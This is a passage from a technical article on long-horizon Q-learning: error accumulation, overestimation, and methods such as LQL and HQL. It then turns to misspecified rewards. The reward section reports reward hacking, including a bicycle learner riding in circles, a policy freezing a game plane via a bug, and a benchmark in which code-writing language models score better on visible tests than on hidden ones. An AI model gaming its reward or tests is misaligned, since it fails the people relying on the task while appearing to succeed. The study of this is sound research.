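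In the derivation by Xu and colleagues, each target is off by the sum of the advantages of the n − 1 later actions, plus any error in the final estimate. If the policy being learned is close to the best one, these advantages are zero or negative, so the errors do not average out. With A as their average, the two effects combine to give

(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. For H = 1,000, a cost of 1 per step and a loss of 0.01 at every n, the formula gives these typical errors:

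| Steps per target | Perfect data | One wasted step per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

In this example, ten-step targets are worse than one-step targets when the data contain more than about one wasted step per 300 actions. The figures are only a guide, because the formula assumes the same noise model as before, ignores interactions between the two kinds of error, and treats the trip as a series of separate n-step blocks. In practice, the loss can also change with n.

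Like offline data, old moves in a replay memory cause this bias, because they come from earlier, worse policies. The random moves of epsilon-greedy exploration also cause it, because they waste steps. Most trajectories contain both good and bad stretches, so no single n suits them all. Xu and colleagues therefore extend a target only through recorded actions whose current Q-values are at least as high as those of a sample of alternatives.

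### Overestimation

The error law applies to a fixed policy, so it leaves out the effect of the "max" in the Q-learning update, which turns random errors into a systematic overestimate. Suppose four actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the four averages about 1.03. That average is about 0.56 with two actions and 1.54 with ten.

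van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that this does not depend on the kind of noise. If m actions are equally good, and their estimates are correct on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). For four actions and C = 1, that is 0.58. The errors can come from random outcomes, a network that is not flexible enough, or one so flexible that it fits the sampled states perfectly and goes wrong between them.

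Bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states, where another "max" can add to it. If new errors of the size in the first example arose at every step, 1,000 undiscounted steps would build up an excess of about 1,000, because errors of the same sign do not cancel. The "max" adds the most bias when actions are nearly equal in value, and little when one is clearly better, because it usually selects that action despite the errors. Far from a goal, most actions are nearly equal in value, so a distant reward makes overestimation worse.

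Overestimated values change the vehicle's choices only if the excess varies between them. In practice it does, so some states look better than they are and the vehicle heads for them. This overestimation arises from the updates themselves, unlike the helpful optimism of high initial values, and van Hasselt and colleagues note that it can slow learning.

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the best next action and the other to evaluate it. If their errors are independent, the second set is no more likely to overrate an action just because the first does. The deep version, Double DQN, chooses the action with the current network and evaluates it with the frozen copy. The copy is an earlier version of the same network, so the two networks' errors are related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the bias as only partly reduced.

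### Why recorded data make it worse

Overestimation is worse offline because the vehicle cannot test an overrated action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls this problem *extrapolation error* and warns that an estimate can be arbitrarily wrong if the logs contain nothing similar. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes how updates can also make the error grow. Raising the value of a recorded action tends to raise the network's estimates for similar, unrecorded actions, which may then raise the target for the next update.

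With continuous actions, the choices a Q-function overrates most are often at the vehicle's limits. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the actions in several datasets with those the learned Q-function rated highest. The recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, while the highest-rated ones were almost always at the boundary of the allowed range. A drone could therefore choose full thrust because the logs contain no examples of what full thrust does.

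A long horizon makes the problem worse because one overestimated value at a late state raises the targets of the states before it. Conservative and implicit Q-learning, described earlier, address this overestimation, but neither removes the other errors that build up along a chain of one-step targets.

### How much data Q-learning needs

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, worked out how the amount of data depends on the horizon. They considered a table with S states and at least two actions per state, A in all, and a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. To bring every Q-value within a distance δ of its true value, for δ below 1, Q-learning needs a number of samples of the order of

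SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ δ²)

apart from logarithmic factors. The best possible methods need only SA / ((1 − γ)³ δ²). The difference is a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the requirement by about 10,000 for Q-learning and by 1,000 for the best methods.

Li and colleagues trace the gap to overestimation. When each state has only one action, there is nothing to maximise over, and the same update rule achieves the better rate. Their proof that Q-learning cannot do better in general uses an example with four states. In one state, two identical actions each give a reward of 1 and usually leave the vehicle where it is, with a small chance of sending it to a state where the reward is always zero. Although the choice between them makes no difference, the "max" in the update keeps selecting whichever estimate is currently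 too high.

One method that reaches the better rate uses the samples to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state, then plans in the resulting model. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, proved that this needs at most a constant multiple of SA × log(SA/p) / ((1 − γ)³ δ²) samples, where p is the allowed probability of failure. They also proved a matching lower limit for methods that decide in advance how many samples to take of each action. This strengthens the comparison, because Li and colleagues had relied on a 2013 lower limit whose proof, according to Zurek and Chen, has gaps. A variant of Q-learning that reduces the random variation in its updates also reaches the better rate without a model, for errors below 1. Li and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether Double Q-learning provably needs less data than ordinary Q-learning.

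These are worst-case results for problems that can give a reward at every step, so a task with a single reward at the end may need less data. They also assume that exploration is solved, because a simulator supplies a fresh sample of every action in every state in each round. Li and colleagues also analysed learning from one continuous trajectory, where 1/μ replaces SA in the main term. Here μ is the share of time that the exploring vehicle spends on its least-visited state-action pair. On the 20-step chain from the previous section, SA is 40, but 1/μ would be about 2.1 million if the vehicle moved at random and returned to the start after each success. If the vehicle never tries some action, μ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

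## Controlled experiments on long tasks and the repairs they tested

When Q-learning fails on a long task, it can be hard to tell whether the vehicle never found the reward or the algorithm failed to pass the reward's value back to earlier steps. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) separated these causes in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* by giving the algorithm all the experience it could need and making the task progressively longer.

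### A combination lock with nothing to explore

The first test was a combination lock with H states and two actions in each, where a wrong action leads back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end, and there is no discounting. The order of the states and the correct action in each are random, so the network has no pattern to exploit and has to memorise all H correct actions.

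The network trained without exploring, on recorded moves drawn evenly from all 2H combinations of state and action, so no action was missing from the data. Park and colleagues compared ordinary one-step DQN with a version that used 64-step targets. The 64-step version needs longer recordings, so it trained on segments that started in random states and contained either 64 correct actions or 64 wrong ones. One-step DQN did worse on these segments than on the evenly drawn moves, so each method had the data that suited it better. Both used Double DQN to limit overestimation and trained for five million updates.

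As H rose from 256 to 4,096, the success rate of one-step DQN fell faster than that of 64-step DQN. The Q-values of one-step DQN were also much further from the true values, with the largest errors in the states furthest from the end. The TD errors of the two versions were similar, so monitoring them alone would have shown little difference between the network that worked and the one that did not. The larger Q-value errors match the error law in the previous section, because value on the longest lock has to pass through 4,096 one-step targets but only 64 targets of 64 steps each.

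Park and colleagues then tried to improve one-step DQN with larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the frozen copy. These changes did little to raise the success rate or reduce the error in the Q-values, while the 64-step version did far better with the default network. The experiment shows that one-step learning takes a great deal of computation as the task grows, but it doesn't rule out that a much larger network with a very low learning rate could solve the longest locks.

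The data also favoured long targets. Each segment contained either only correct or only wrong actions, which is rare in real flight logs, so a 64-step target for a correct action never included a later mistake.

### A billion recorded moves

The lock is artificial, so Park and colleagues also asked whether more data would let existing methods solve long robot tasks. One reason for doubt, noted in the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, is that most real-world successes of reinforcement learning have come from on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn from fresh trials of the current policy.

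The tasks came from *OGBench* (2025), which introduced a public collection of simulated environments and recorded data for learning to reach goals. Its 8 types of environment and 85 datasets are designed to test abilities such as long-horizon reasoning and combining parts of different recordings. Park and colleagues chose four very hard tasks. In one, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. In two others, a robot arm solves puzzles of 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, cube-octuple, the arm moves eight cubes to specified positions. The reward depends only on whether the robot has reached the goal.

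Scripted controllers wandered through the maze, moved cubes and pressed buttons at random, generating up to one billion moves per environment, about 1,000 times the usual size of an offline dataset. The learner received exact positions instead of camera images. Park and colleagues removed goals that might require behaviour outside the data, and checked that the same methods learned well from the same kind of data with only two cubes or 16 buttons.

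They tested four standard methods:

- implicit Q-learning (IQL)
- SAC+BC, a version of soft actor-critic with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions
- contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which estimates values from the states that actually followed each action, without bootstrapping
- flow behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and learns no values

None of the methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion moves, and all failed completely on cube-octuple. Their scores often levelled off far below 100%. CRL did much better than the bootstrapping methods in the humanoid maze, which suggests that bootstrapping was part of the problem there.

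More computing power did not fix this. A 591-million-parameter version of SAC+BC, about 35 times the original size, took eight days to train and improved on some tasks without mastering them. Park and colleagues tried nine kinds of changes, including Transformers, larger batches and five times as much training. Several helped in the humanoid maze, but none helped consistently across the four tasks.

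Replacing SAC+BC's one-step targets with n-step targets, while keeping the same network and training objective, substantially improved results on many of the tasks. It did not solve cube-octuple, where the main difficulty seems to be learning the policy. Even with perfect values, a single policy network has to learn the right immediate movement for every combination of current position and distant goal. A hierarchical policy makes this easier by first picking a nearby subgoal. On cube-octuple, such a policy achieved some success by imitation alone, without learning any values.

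Park and colleagues combined both ideas in a method called SHARSA. One network is trained on the recordings to propose states that the robot could reach n steps later on its way to the goal. A value function, trained with n-step targets, rates these states. When the robot acts, SHARSA generates several proposals, picks the highest-rated one and uses a second imitation network to select the movements. The value function is trained with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of continuing as in the recordings rather than that of the best possible behaviour. Because the SARSA update has no "max", SHARSA is not strictly a repaired form of Q-learning.

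SHARSA and a variant that also rates individual movements were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. Learning the values with IQL instead of SARSA did not improve results further. No method reached 100% on every task, and more data did not always improve SHARSA's results. SHARSA also relies on the recorded behaviour being nearly optimal over short stretches, a weakness it shares with ordinary n-step targets.

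### Penalties for impossible values

Two methods from 2026 are designed to learn from long recordings without copying the mistakes in them. Long-Horizon Q-Learning (LQL), by Abraham and colleagues, keeps the one-step target and adds penalties when value estimates far apart on a trajectory are inconsistent. It relies on the fact that acting optimally from now on cannot be worse, on average, than following the recorded actions for a while and acting optimally afterwards.

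Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and a recording takes ten steps from state A to state B. If the best action in A is worth −50, no action in B can be worth more than −40, because otherwise the vehicle could follow the recording to B and do better than −50 from A. If the network's estimate for the recorded action in B is −30, LQL pushes it down. The recording also sets a lower limit. If the best action in B is worth −35, the first recorded action, taken in A, must be worth at least −45, because following the recording achieves that much. If the network's estimate for that action is −60, LQL pushes it up.

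LQL squares each violation of the limits and adds it to the ordinary TD loss, so values within the limits add no penalty. A recording full of detours produces a weak lower limit, which does not reduce the estimated value of a good action the way an n-step target would. The penalties reuse values already computed for the TD loss, so training took only 4.7% longer on average.

Abraham and colleagues tested LQL in OGBench's giant humanoid maze, where an attempt can last 4,000 steps. All methods first trained on recorded data and then practised in the simulator. These are the average success rates over five goals:

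| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One-step targets | 0% |
| 4-step targets | 38% |
| 8-step targets | 26% |
| 16-step targets | 14% |
| 64-step targets | 6% |
| LQL with 64-step trajectories | 76% |

In the n-step runs, a few extra steps helped but more did harm, as the theory predicts for imperfect data. Every reward in this maze is 0 or −1, so no true Q-value can be above zero, yet in 14 of 15 one-step runs the average Q-value rose above zero and its magnitude eventually exceeded 900. With LQL, the values stayed in the possible range.

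LQL also samples its training data in trajectories instead of single moves, which could have explained the improvement. When Abraham and colleagues kept the trajectories but removed the penalties, performance fell substantially. LQL did not always outperform n-step targets. On two robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations, one type of policy reached 88% with either LQL or 8-step targets, but only 5% with one-step targets. With two other types of policy, LQL led by more than ten percentage points.

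The limits hold only on average when outcomes are random. If a lucky gust carries a drone to its goal, the recorded return is higher than the best policy's average return, and using it as a lower limit pushes the value estimate too high. Abraham and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the robots' actions, and LQL still did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level.

### Choosing which targets to extend

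Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), by Xu and colleagues, changes the target. A separate network learns to imitate the recordings, then proposes N candidate actions for each state in a window of, say, 16 recorded actions. The Q-network rates the candidates and the recorded action. If the recorded action rates at least as high as the best candidate, a gate at that state is open and the target can extend through the recorded action. Otherwise the gate is closed.

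HQL then computes the targets from the end of the window to the beginning. Without discounting, the target for the move at step t is

Y(t) = r(t) + B(t+1) + c(t+1) × [Y(t+1) − Q(t+1)]

Here r(t) is the reward, B(t+1) is the rating of the best candidate in the next state, and Q(t+1) is the current rating of the recorded action there. The gate c(t+1) is 0 when closed, which leaves an ordinary one-step target, and 1 when open, which adds the difference between the later target and the network's current estimate.

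For example, suppose a vehicle receives a reward of −1 per step and makes two good moves followed by a step backwards. After the first move, the best candidate and the recorded second move are both rated −8, so the gate is open. After the second move, the best candidate is rated −8 but the recorded step backwards only −10, so the gate is closed. The target for the second move is −1 − 8 = −9. The target for the first is −1 − 8 + [−9 − (−8)] = −10, which equals two observed rewards plus the best rating after the second move. If the best rating after the step backwards is −9, an ordinary three-step target for the first move would be −3 − 9 = −12, which is lower because it includes the effect of the step backwards.

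Earlier corrections for multi-step targets compare how likely the old and new policies are to take each action. The gate does not need these probabilities, which many modern robot policies cannot easily provide. Xu and colleagues show that the gate is the limiting case of a valid correction of this earlier kind. They also tried softer gates that let part of a later correction through, but none had a higher average success rate than the all-or-nothing gate, although they ran this comparison only once per task.

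To test the gate on imperfect data, Xu and colleagues returned to the combination lock and added mistakes to the recordings. Each window began with one of the 2H state-action pairs and continued with correct actions, some of which they randomly replaced with wrong ones. They varied the proportion of windows without an added mistake from 100% down to 25%, and H from 512 to 4,096.

With clean data, the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold from the shortest lock to the longest, while 64-step targets and HQL avoided this growth. But 64-step learning failed even when only about one window in eight contained an added mistake. HQL had a smaller error than both at every length. The lock is an unusually harsh test of long targets, because a wrong action sends the learner back to the start and can waste thousands of steps, while a small detour in a flight log would do less damage.

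Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on six OGBench configurations with five tasks each. These included cube and drawer tasks for a robot arm and mazes for four-legged and humanoid robots, with time limits from 500 to 4,000 steps. Every method trained for a million updates on recorded data, then for another million in the simulator, with the same number of targets per update. HQL reached a mean success rate of 0.74, compared with 0.49 for 8-step targets, the best of the conventional TD methods. A version with the same windows but no gate had the lowest average, so the gate was essential to HQL's performance.

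Most of HQL's targets (77%) covered only one step, while 17% covered two and 6% covered three to six, for an average of about 1.3 steps. If the extensions were spread evenly along a trajectory, the error law would give an error only about 12% smaller than with one-step targets, so a generally shorter chain cannot explain the result. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the choice of which targets to extend. The gate opens for actions that the network rates highly, which the final policy is also most likely to take, so the chain may be much shorter along the paths that policy follows.

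Practice contributed a large part of the final scores. HQL averaged 40% and LQL 34% after training on recordings alone, and 74% and 62% after practice. In the giant maze for the four-legged robot, HQL rose from 1% to 87%. A drone operator with old flight logs and no good simulator could expect results closer to those from recordings alone.

Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. In the giant humanoid maze, HQL reached 28%, while Abraham and colleagues reported 76% for LQL. But LQL used 100 million recorded moves, compared with HQL's four million, and each LQL update used 16 times as many moves as an HQL update had targets.

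### Longer decisions and imitation

Making each decision longer also shortens the chain. *Q-chunking* treats a short sequence of actions, or chunk, as a single decision and learns one value for it. With chunks of eight actions, a 4,000-step attempt contains 500 decisions. Each target includes only rewards from the chunk it evaluates, so later mistakes in a recording do not bias it as they bias an n-step target.

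In the OGBench comparison by Xu and colleagues, Q-chunking averaged 45%. It solved the two-cube and drawer tasks every time and failed completely in both humanoid mazes. The humanoid has 21 controls, so an eight-action chunk consists of 168 numbers, and a few random candidates are unlikely to include a good combination. The robot also cannot react to anything that happens during a chunk, so a drone using long chunks would briefly fly without responding to wind or obstacles. A version of HQL that applies the gate to whole chunks raised the average to 81%, but it reached only 29% in the giant humanoid maze.

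Chunking also changes how a policy behaves, apart from any effect on the values. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, studied this in OCBench, a newer set of 28 simulated robot-arm tasks. Almost all of them give a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The scripts that produce the demonstrations imitate human habits by moving smoothly, varying their methods and sometimes making mistakes. On two tasks, policies that imitated one action at a time failed almost completely, even with a continuous supply of new demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. These policies used no value function, so shorter bootstrapping alone cannot explain the success of Q-chunking.

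Park and Levine tested only imitation and left reinforcement learning outside the paper's scope. Xu and colleagues tested Q-learning on eight of the OCBench tasks, using chunks of 25 actions for every method. The chunked version of HQL reached a mean success rate of 0.82, compared with 0.53 for 100-step targets and 0.46 for 200-step targets. They ran each method only once per task. They also did not test ordinary Q-chunking, so it is unclear how much of HQL's advantage would remain against a chunked method without long targets.

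Three of these tasks allow a rough comparison with imitation. The imitation figures cover the three methods that Park and Levine tested, and the others come from Xu and colleagues:

| Task | Imitation | Q-learning with 100- or 200-step targets | Chunked HQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 16–21% | 15% | 91% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 5–8% | 17% | 76% |
| Drawer, window and blocks, medium | 7–27% | 12% | 53% |

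The comparison is unfair to imitation because the imitation policies learned only from recordings, while both Q-learning methods also trained in the simulator for 1.5 million steps. The network sizes also differed. Still, Q-learning with very long targets had the same simulator training as HQL and did not clearly beat imitation on these tasks, so simulator training alone does not explain HQL's results.

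The quality of the demonstrations matters too. On the two button puzzles, only 11% and 9% of the demonstrations succeeded, which left few good examples to imitate. On the simplest block task, 88% succeeded, and imitation did about as well as Q-learning. Q-learning is most useful when the demonstrations contain good moves but few good complete trajectories, because it can combine those moves into a better trajectory.

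### How much of the failure is due to one-step learning

The lock experiment gives the clearest evidence that one-step learning itself can be at fault, because the data covered every action, the reward was correct and the network was large enough to succeed with longer targets. On the robot tasks, changing only the number of steps in the target also produced large improvements. However, LQL uses one-step targets throughout, and HQL uses them most of the time. One-step targets can therefore work on long tasks, and the weakness is in relying on a long chain of them without something else to keep the values consistent over many steps.

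Part of the difficulty is that errors can accumulate in any method that bootstraps. Longer targets and subgoals reduce the number of bootstrapping steps but do not eliminate them. HQL's gate also depends on the Q-network's ranking of actions, so if the network overrates a bad recorded action, the gate opens and the target includes the mistake. CRL avoids bootstrapping, and its advantage in the humanoid maze suggests that this can help, but it failed on cube-octuple along with the other methods.

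The cube-octuple result also means that better value estimates are not always enough. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, had already pointed to policies that generalise poorly to new states, and found that data covering more situations could help even if the recorded behaviour was worse. How much each cause contributes varies by task, so the experiments do not support a single percentage for each. Target length mattered a great deal in the lock, while a hierarchical policy was necessary for any real progress with eight cubes.

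All these results come from simulators that reported the robot's state accurately, and in most tests the robot moved with little or no randomness. The mazes are the closest to finding a flight path, but none of the tasks involved wind, faulty position estimates or a limited battery. The simulators also detected exactly when the robot had completed its task, so the reward was sparse but correct. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about how these methods behave when the reward is wrong.

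## Evidence on badly specified rewards

A reward can be wrong because it lacks a term, because its terms have the wrong weights, or because the learner can exploit a term the designer added to speed up learning, and each fault needs a different fix.

On the grid with forbidden cells, changing the size of the arrival reward never makes the legal route score higher. The designer has to add a penalty for entering those cells and make it large enough. Suppose each move and each forbidden cell carries a penalty of 1, with no discounting. An 18-move route through one forbidden cell has a total penalty of 19, compared with 20 for the legal 20-move route. Although the reward now includes every relevant factor, the vehicle still takes the illegal route unless the forbidden-cell penalty exceeds 2. Choosing weights is also a problem for communication drones, whose rewards often combine signal quality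 with flight time or energy.

A hint is a reward for something the designer wants only as a step towards the goal, such as passing a checkpoint. The vehicle may collect the hint and never reach the goal.

Researchers call such exploitation *reward hacking*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from flawed environments, where the scoring is reasonable but a simulator bug lets the learner bypass the task. Researchers usually correct a flawed environment by fixing the simulator rather than the reward, although the boundary between the two categories is fuzzy.

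### When circling scores more than arriving

A vehicle can fly laps of 10 moves that end back at the start and earn 1 each for passing a checkpoint. It can also fly to a goal 50 moves away, which earns 10 and ends the attempt. With γ = 0.99, the two behaviours score:

- circling forever: γ⁹ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁹ + … = γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 9.55
- flying straight to the goal: 10γ⁴⁹ ≈ 6.11

A Q-learner with perfect values therefore circles and never reaches the goal, because it faces the same choice after every lap. Changing the discount factor does not help, since the goal scores higher only if 10γ⁴⁰(1 − γ¹⁰) is greater than 1, and its maximum is about 0.82. The designer could raise the goal reward above 15.6, or give the checkpoint reward only once and include in the state whether the vehicle has collected it.

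As the vehicle's estimates of the two totals become more accurate, it does what the designer wanted less often. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3, the vehicle wrongly rates the goal higher about 21% of the time, and therefore does what the designer wanted. With a standard deviation of 1, it does so 0.7% of the time.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point.

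Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, systematically tested whether more capable learners do more harm. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on the flawed rewards, scored them on the intended ones, and varied the size of the networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

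In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored lower on the intended objective, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto the highway. Larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down.

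The type of fault seemed to matter. Wrong weights caused a drop in only one of four cases, while leaving out a relevant quantity or measuring the wrong one caused a drop in three of four. The ninth reward measured speed on only part of the road and also caused a drop. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but wrong weights do no harm if the same behaviour is best under the right weights. Some Riverraid policies exploited a simulator bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

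By contrast, the newer *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger code-writing language models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible tests and on hidden tests, though the gap was never zero. Those models could infer what the designer wanted from a written specification, whereas a vehicle trained with Q-learning receives only the reward.

### Hints that keep the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of hint that cannot change which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

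F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

(This Φ has nothing to do with the normal distribution.) Over a trajectory of T moves through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted hints add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, the first term on the right disappears. If the attempt never ends, that term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the vehicle starts. Similarly, the hint lowers the true Q-values of all actions in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

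Potential-based shaping solves the problem of the vehicle that paced back and forth next to the goal. Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.99. From the cell next to the goal, stepping away earns −0.98 and stepping back earns 1.01. A round trip therefore earns 0.0199 after discounting, and pacing forever earns exactly 1, the same as entering the goal immediately. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can still collect some shaping reward, as it does here. But it cannot collect more in total than other behaviour from the same state, so the reward for arrival makes entering the goal better than pacing.

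Ng and colleagues also proved that a hint must have this form, apart from harmless changes such as rescaling all the rewards, to preserve the best policy whatever the dynamics and original reward are. Other hints may be safe in a particular task, but the designer would have to show why.

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. Suppose the potential is 18 minus the distance to the goal, and the designer forgets to set it to zero where a crash ends the attempt. A drone that crashes one cell from the goal then keeps a bonus of 17γ^T, which is larger the sooner it crashes there.

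A good potential can also reduce the number of states through which value has to propagate. If Φ(s) equals the optimal value of s, the best action in every state has a shaped Q-value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the first reward already contains the information that would otherwise come from the goal. The designer does not know these values but can estimate them. Ng and colleagues did this in a grid world where a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

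*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, but they were much less sensitive to scaling.

Potential-based shaping cannot correct a badly specified reward, because it preserves the best policy under the original reward. If that reward ignores forbidden cells, the route through them remains the best. If it rewards every lap, any potential shifts the scores for circling and arriving by the same amount, so circling still scores 3.44 more.

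### How experts write rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, mostly in simulators. They examined ten in detail and asked the authors for missing information. They checked the reward itself, so their results do not depend on the learning algorithm.

They judged that 13 of the 19 rewards contained hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Eight of these rewards came from the ten papers they examined in detail. None of those eight papers separated the hints from the intended reward or discussed whether the hints preserved the best policy. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

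Knox and colleagues then compared a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to calculate both scores without discounting, and seven of those nine rewards gave the crash the higher score.

To test the weights further, they calculated the crash rate at which each reward scores driving and staying parked equally. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point satisfies

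score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, a crash −100 and staying parked 0. The break-even p is 0.5, so a car that crashes on 49% of its trips still scores better than one that stays parked. For the break-even point to be one crash per million successful trips, a crash would have to score −100 million. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would score better by driving than by staying parked if its crash rate were about 2,000 times that estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

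A huge crash penalty could teach an unskilled learner never to move. Knox and colleagues answer this objection by suggesting that the designer start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as driving improves. The final reward should describe what people want, regardless of the learner's current ability.

All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted their rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loops, perhaps because the designers had already noticed and removed them. Only one of the ten papers fully reported its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an attempt, although these can determine whether an agent gains more reward by looping.

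In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed 30 people designing rewards. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth; 17 were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it became thirsty with a probability of 10% at each step. The aim was to maximise the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent was not hungry. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and also chose an algorithm and its settings.

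Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward, so poor training could not affect the result. For 53% of participants, that policy failed the task in at least one arrangement of food and water. Of the rewards, 83% worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% also worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, although the ranking of the states looks sensible. The trip to the food risks penalties, while the 0.3 accumulates at the water, as the checkpoint reward does with each lap. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.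 Almost all (97%) added hints, although every available algorithm could learn from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger.

Booth and colleagues also reported that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 analysed) fitted their reward too closely to one algorithm or its settings. They counted a case whenever an earlier reward by the same person beat the final one by at least 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, with any of three standard algorithms. That margin is only four steps per attempt, so the figure may include minor differences. The finding about invalid rewards is stronger because it does not depend on such a threshold. Both findings come from a single artificial task, but designing rewards by trial and error is common outside it. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward that way.

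### Drone acrobatics

Some goals are hard to express as a formula. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues trained a quadrotor drone to fly continuous vertical loops (powerloops). Their hand-written reward combined a bonus for speed along a target circle, a penalty for leaving the circle's plane, and a small penalty for abrupt control changes.

They trained one policy with this reward and others with rewards learned from comparisons between short clips of flight. They always used PPO, not Q-learning. The earlier preference method, Preference PPO, trains networks to predict which clip wins a comparison, then trains the policy on the predicted rewards. The new method, Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), measures uncertainty by how much five such networks disagree. When they disagree, it makes less confident predictions and gives the drone a bonus for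 exploring those situations. It also resets the worst network before each retraining.

In the main simulator test, a program supplied 1,000 comparisons by always choosing the clip with the higher hand-written reward. The policies then received scores on that same reward. These are averages of the best scores in three runs, with standard deviations:

| Training | Score | Share of the hand-written reward's result |
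|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 100% |
| Preference PPO | 239 ± 158 | 55.2% |
| REC | 382 ± 81 | 88.4% |

The percentages measure how well each method recovered a known reward from comparisons, not how much people liked the flights. The results also varied widely between runs. The difference between the two preference methods is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so three runs do not establish that REC is better. They also do not show which part of REC helped, because adding the exploration bonus lowered the average from 281 to 154, and adding the resets then raised it to 382.

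Merk and colleagues then replaced the program with a person. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs and gave 1,000 usable answers, and the process took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training. Of the 924 answers that were not ties, the annotator agreed with the hand-written reward on 561, or 60.7%, compared with about half for random choice.

Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward misses qualities people care about, such as smoothness and timing. That is plausible, but the figure comes from one annotator, and they did not measure how consistently that person or others would judge the same pairs. They also selected many pairs because the reward networks disagreed about them, and such pairs may be unusually hard to judge. Both could lower agreement even if the reward were good.

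The policy trained on the annotator's choices and the policy trained on the hand-written reward both flew powerloops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. People did not compare the finished flights, so it is unclear which they would have preferred. Another policy, trained only on human comparisons, flew a vertical figure of eight for which nobody had written a reward.

Comparisons can also omit relevant information. An annotator comparing videos cannot see thrust or energy use, and the camera angle affects how a manoeuvre looks. A drone could therefore learn flights that look good but waste battery power.

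### Tests instead of weights

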